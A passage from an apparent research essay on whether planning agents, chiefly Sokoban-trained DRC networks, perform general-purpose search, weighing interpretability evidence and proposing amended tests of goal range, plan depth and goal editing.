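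It is less clear whether to call this procedure a search. Bush and colleagues think it resembles a parallel search from both ends, in which the network evaluates its plans and revises them. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word for generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They found no activations that represent the value of a plan, and the levels that needed more thinking time weren't the ones where A* had to examine more positions. The 2025 paper found that paths compete, with the more strongly activated path suppressing the weaker one, but this need not involve predicting how well either would turn out.

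These networks can't be scored for goal range because the game has only one goal. It always gives 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it deducts 0.1 for every step. The targets move from level to level, but the agent is never given a different goal, such as clearing a corridor or trapping a box in a corner. Editing the network's plan changed its route but not its goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a poor plan partway through, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. An evaluator who counted the missing score as zero would overlook some of the best evidence of planning in any trained network.

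Internal evidence is also easy to miss. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents Bush and colleagues' question and a trained network, but not their results. The best system rediscovered 76 per cent of the findings on average, but missed the finding that the network plans from both ends.

### A sharp line or a continuum

A threshold makes most sense if general-purpose search arrives suddenly. Wentworth thought a system might gain capability rapidly once it acquired such a search, especially if it had already learned many general heuristics. He expects most heuristics to serve many goals, so a system could learn them while pursuing only a few goals. If it later developed general-purpose search, it could immediately use all of them for every goal. If so, an agent's goal range would stay narrow for much of its training and then widen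 abruptly.

Others expect a continuum. They think networks contain small, specialised pieces of search that switch on in particular contexts, and that a network uses them for more kinds of problem as its simpler rules stop working. The Craftax agent's reflexes would be near one end and A* near the other. Goal range would then widen gradually, and any cutoff would be arbitrary.

The closest evidence comes from training records in Sokoban. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps, though on hard levels it grew a little more until about 200 million. Bush and colleagues checked their network after every million steps of early training and found that thinking time began to help reliably only once the network's plans were clearly readable in its activations. Planning evidently developed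 early, but because the game has only one goal, we can't tell from these records whether planning became useful for many goals at the same time.

A jump in the score could also come from how the score is calculated. If an agent's chance of getting each move right rises smoothly from 0.9 to 0.99, its chance of completing a 20-move plan rises from 12 to 82 per cent. A test for a sharp line should therefore plot the success rate per move as well as per plan, on goals the agent has never trained on. If both rates jumped together across many unrelated goals, that would support Wentworth's expectation.

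### Which thresholds survive

Three of the four thresholds are still useful once amended, but the fourth, which requires a single location, is useful only for a different purpose.

| Amended threshold | What a pass would be evidence of |
|---|---|
| High and equal competence on trained goals and on goals drawn at random from a family too large to store | The agent works out its answers instead of recalling them |
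| For held-out goals, an edit that stays the same size as plans get longer | The agent supplies the plan |
| Success at a stated depth on goals whose steps interfere with one another | The agent's policy reflects the later consequences of its actions |
| One location that sets every goal | Someone can redirect the agent by editing that location |

An agent that passed the first three tests in the table on a broad family of goals would meet Wentworth's definition for that family. To meet Sourbut's, it would also have to weigh alternatives. To show that it does, researchers would have to find competing plans inside the network, change the predicted outcome of one and see whether the agent switched to another. Improvement with extra time isn't enough evidence, because Flint's square-root program also gets closer to its answer with every step and never compares two candidates.

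Sokoban would be a good place to try this if its rules were broader. Researchers could train a DRC network with an extra input that names one of many goals, such as clearing a corridor, gathering the boxes together or putting a particular box on a particular target. They could hold some combinations out of training. They already know which channels hold the plan in existing networks, so they could check whether the network uses the same channels and path-extending weights for the new goals.
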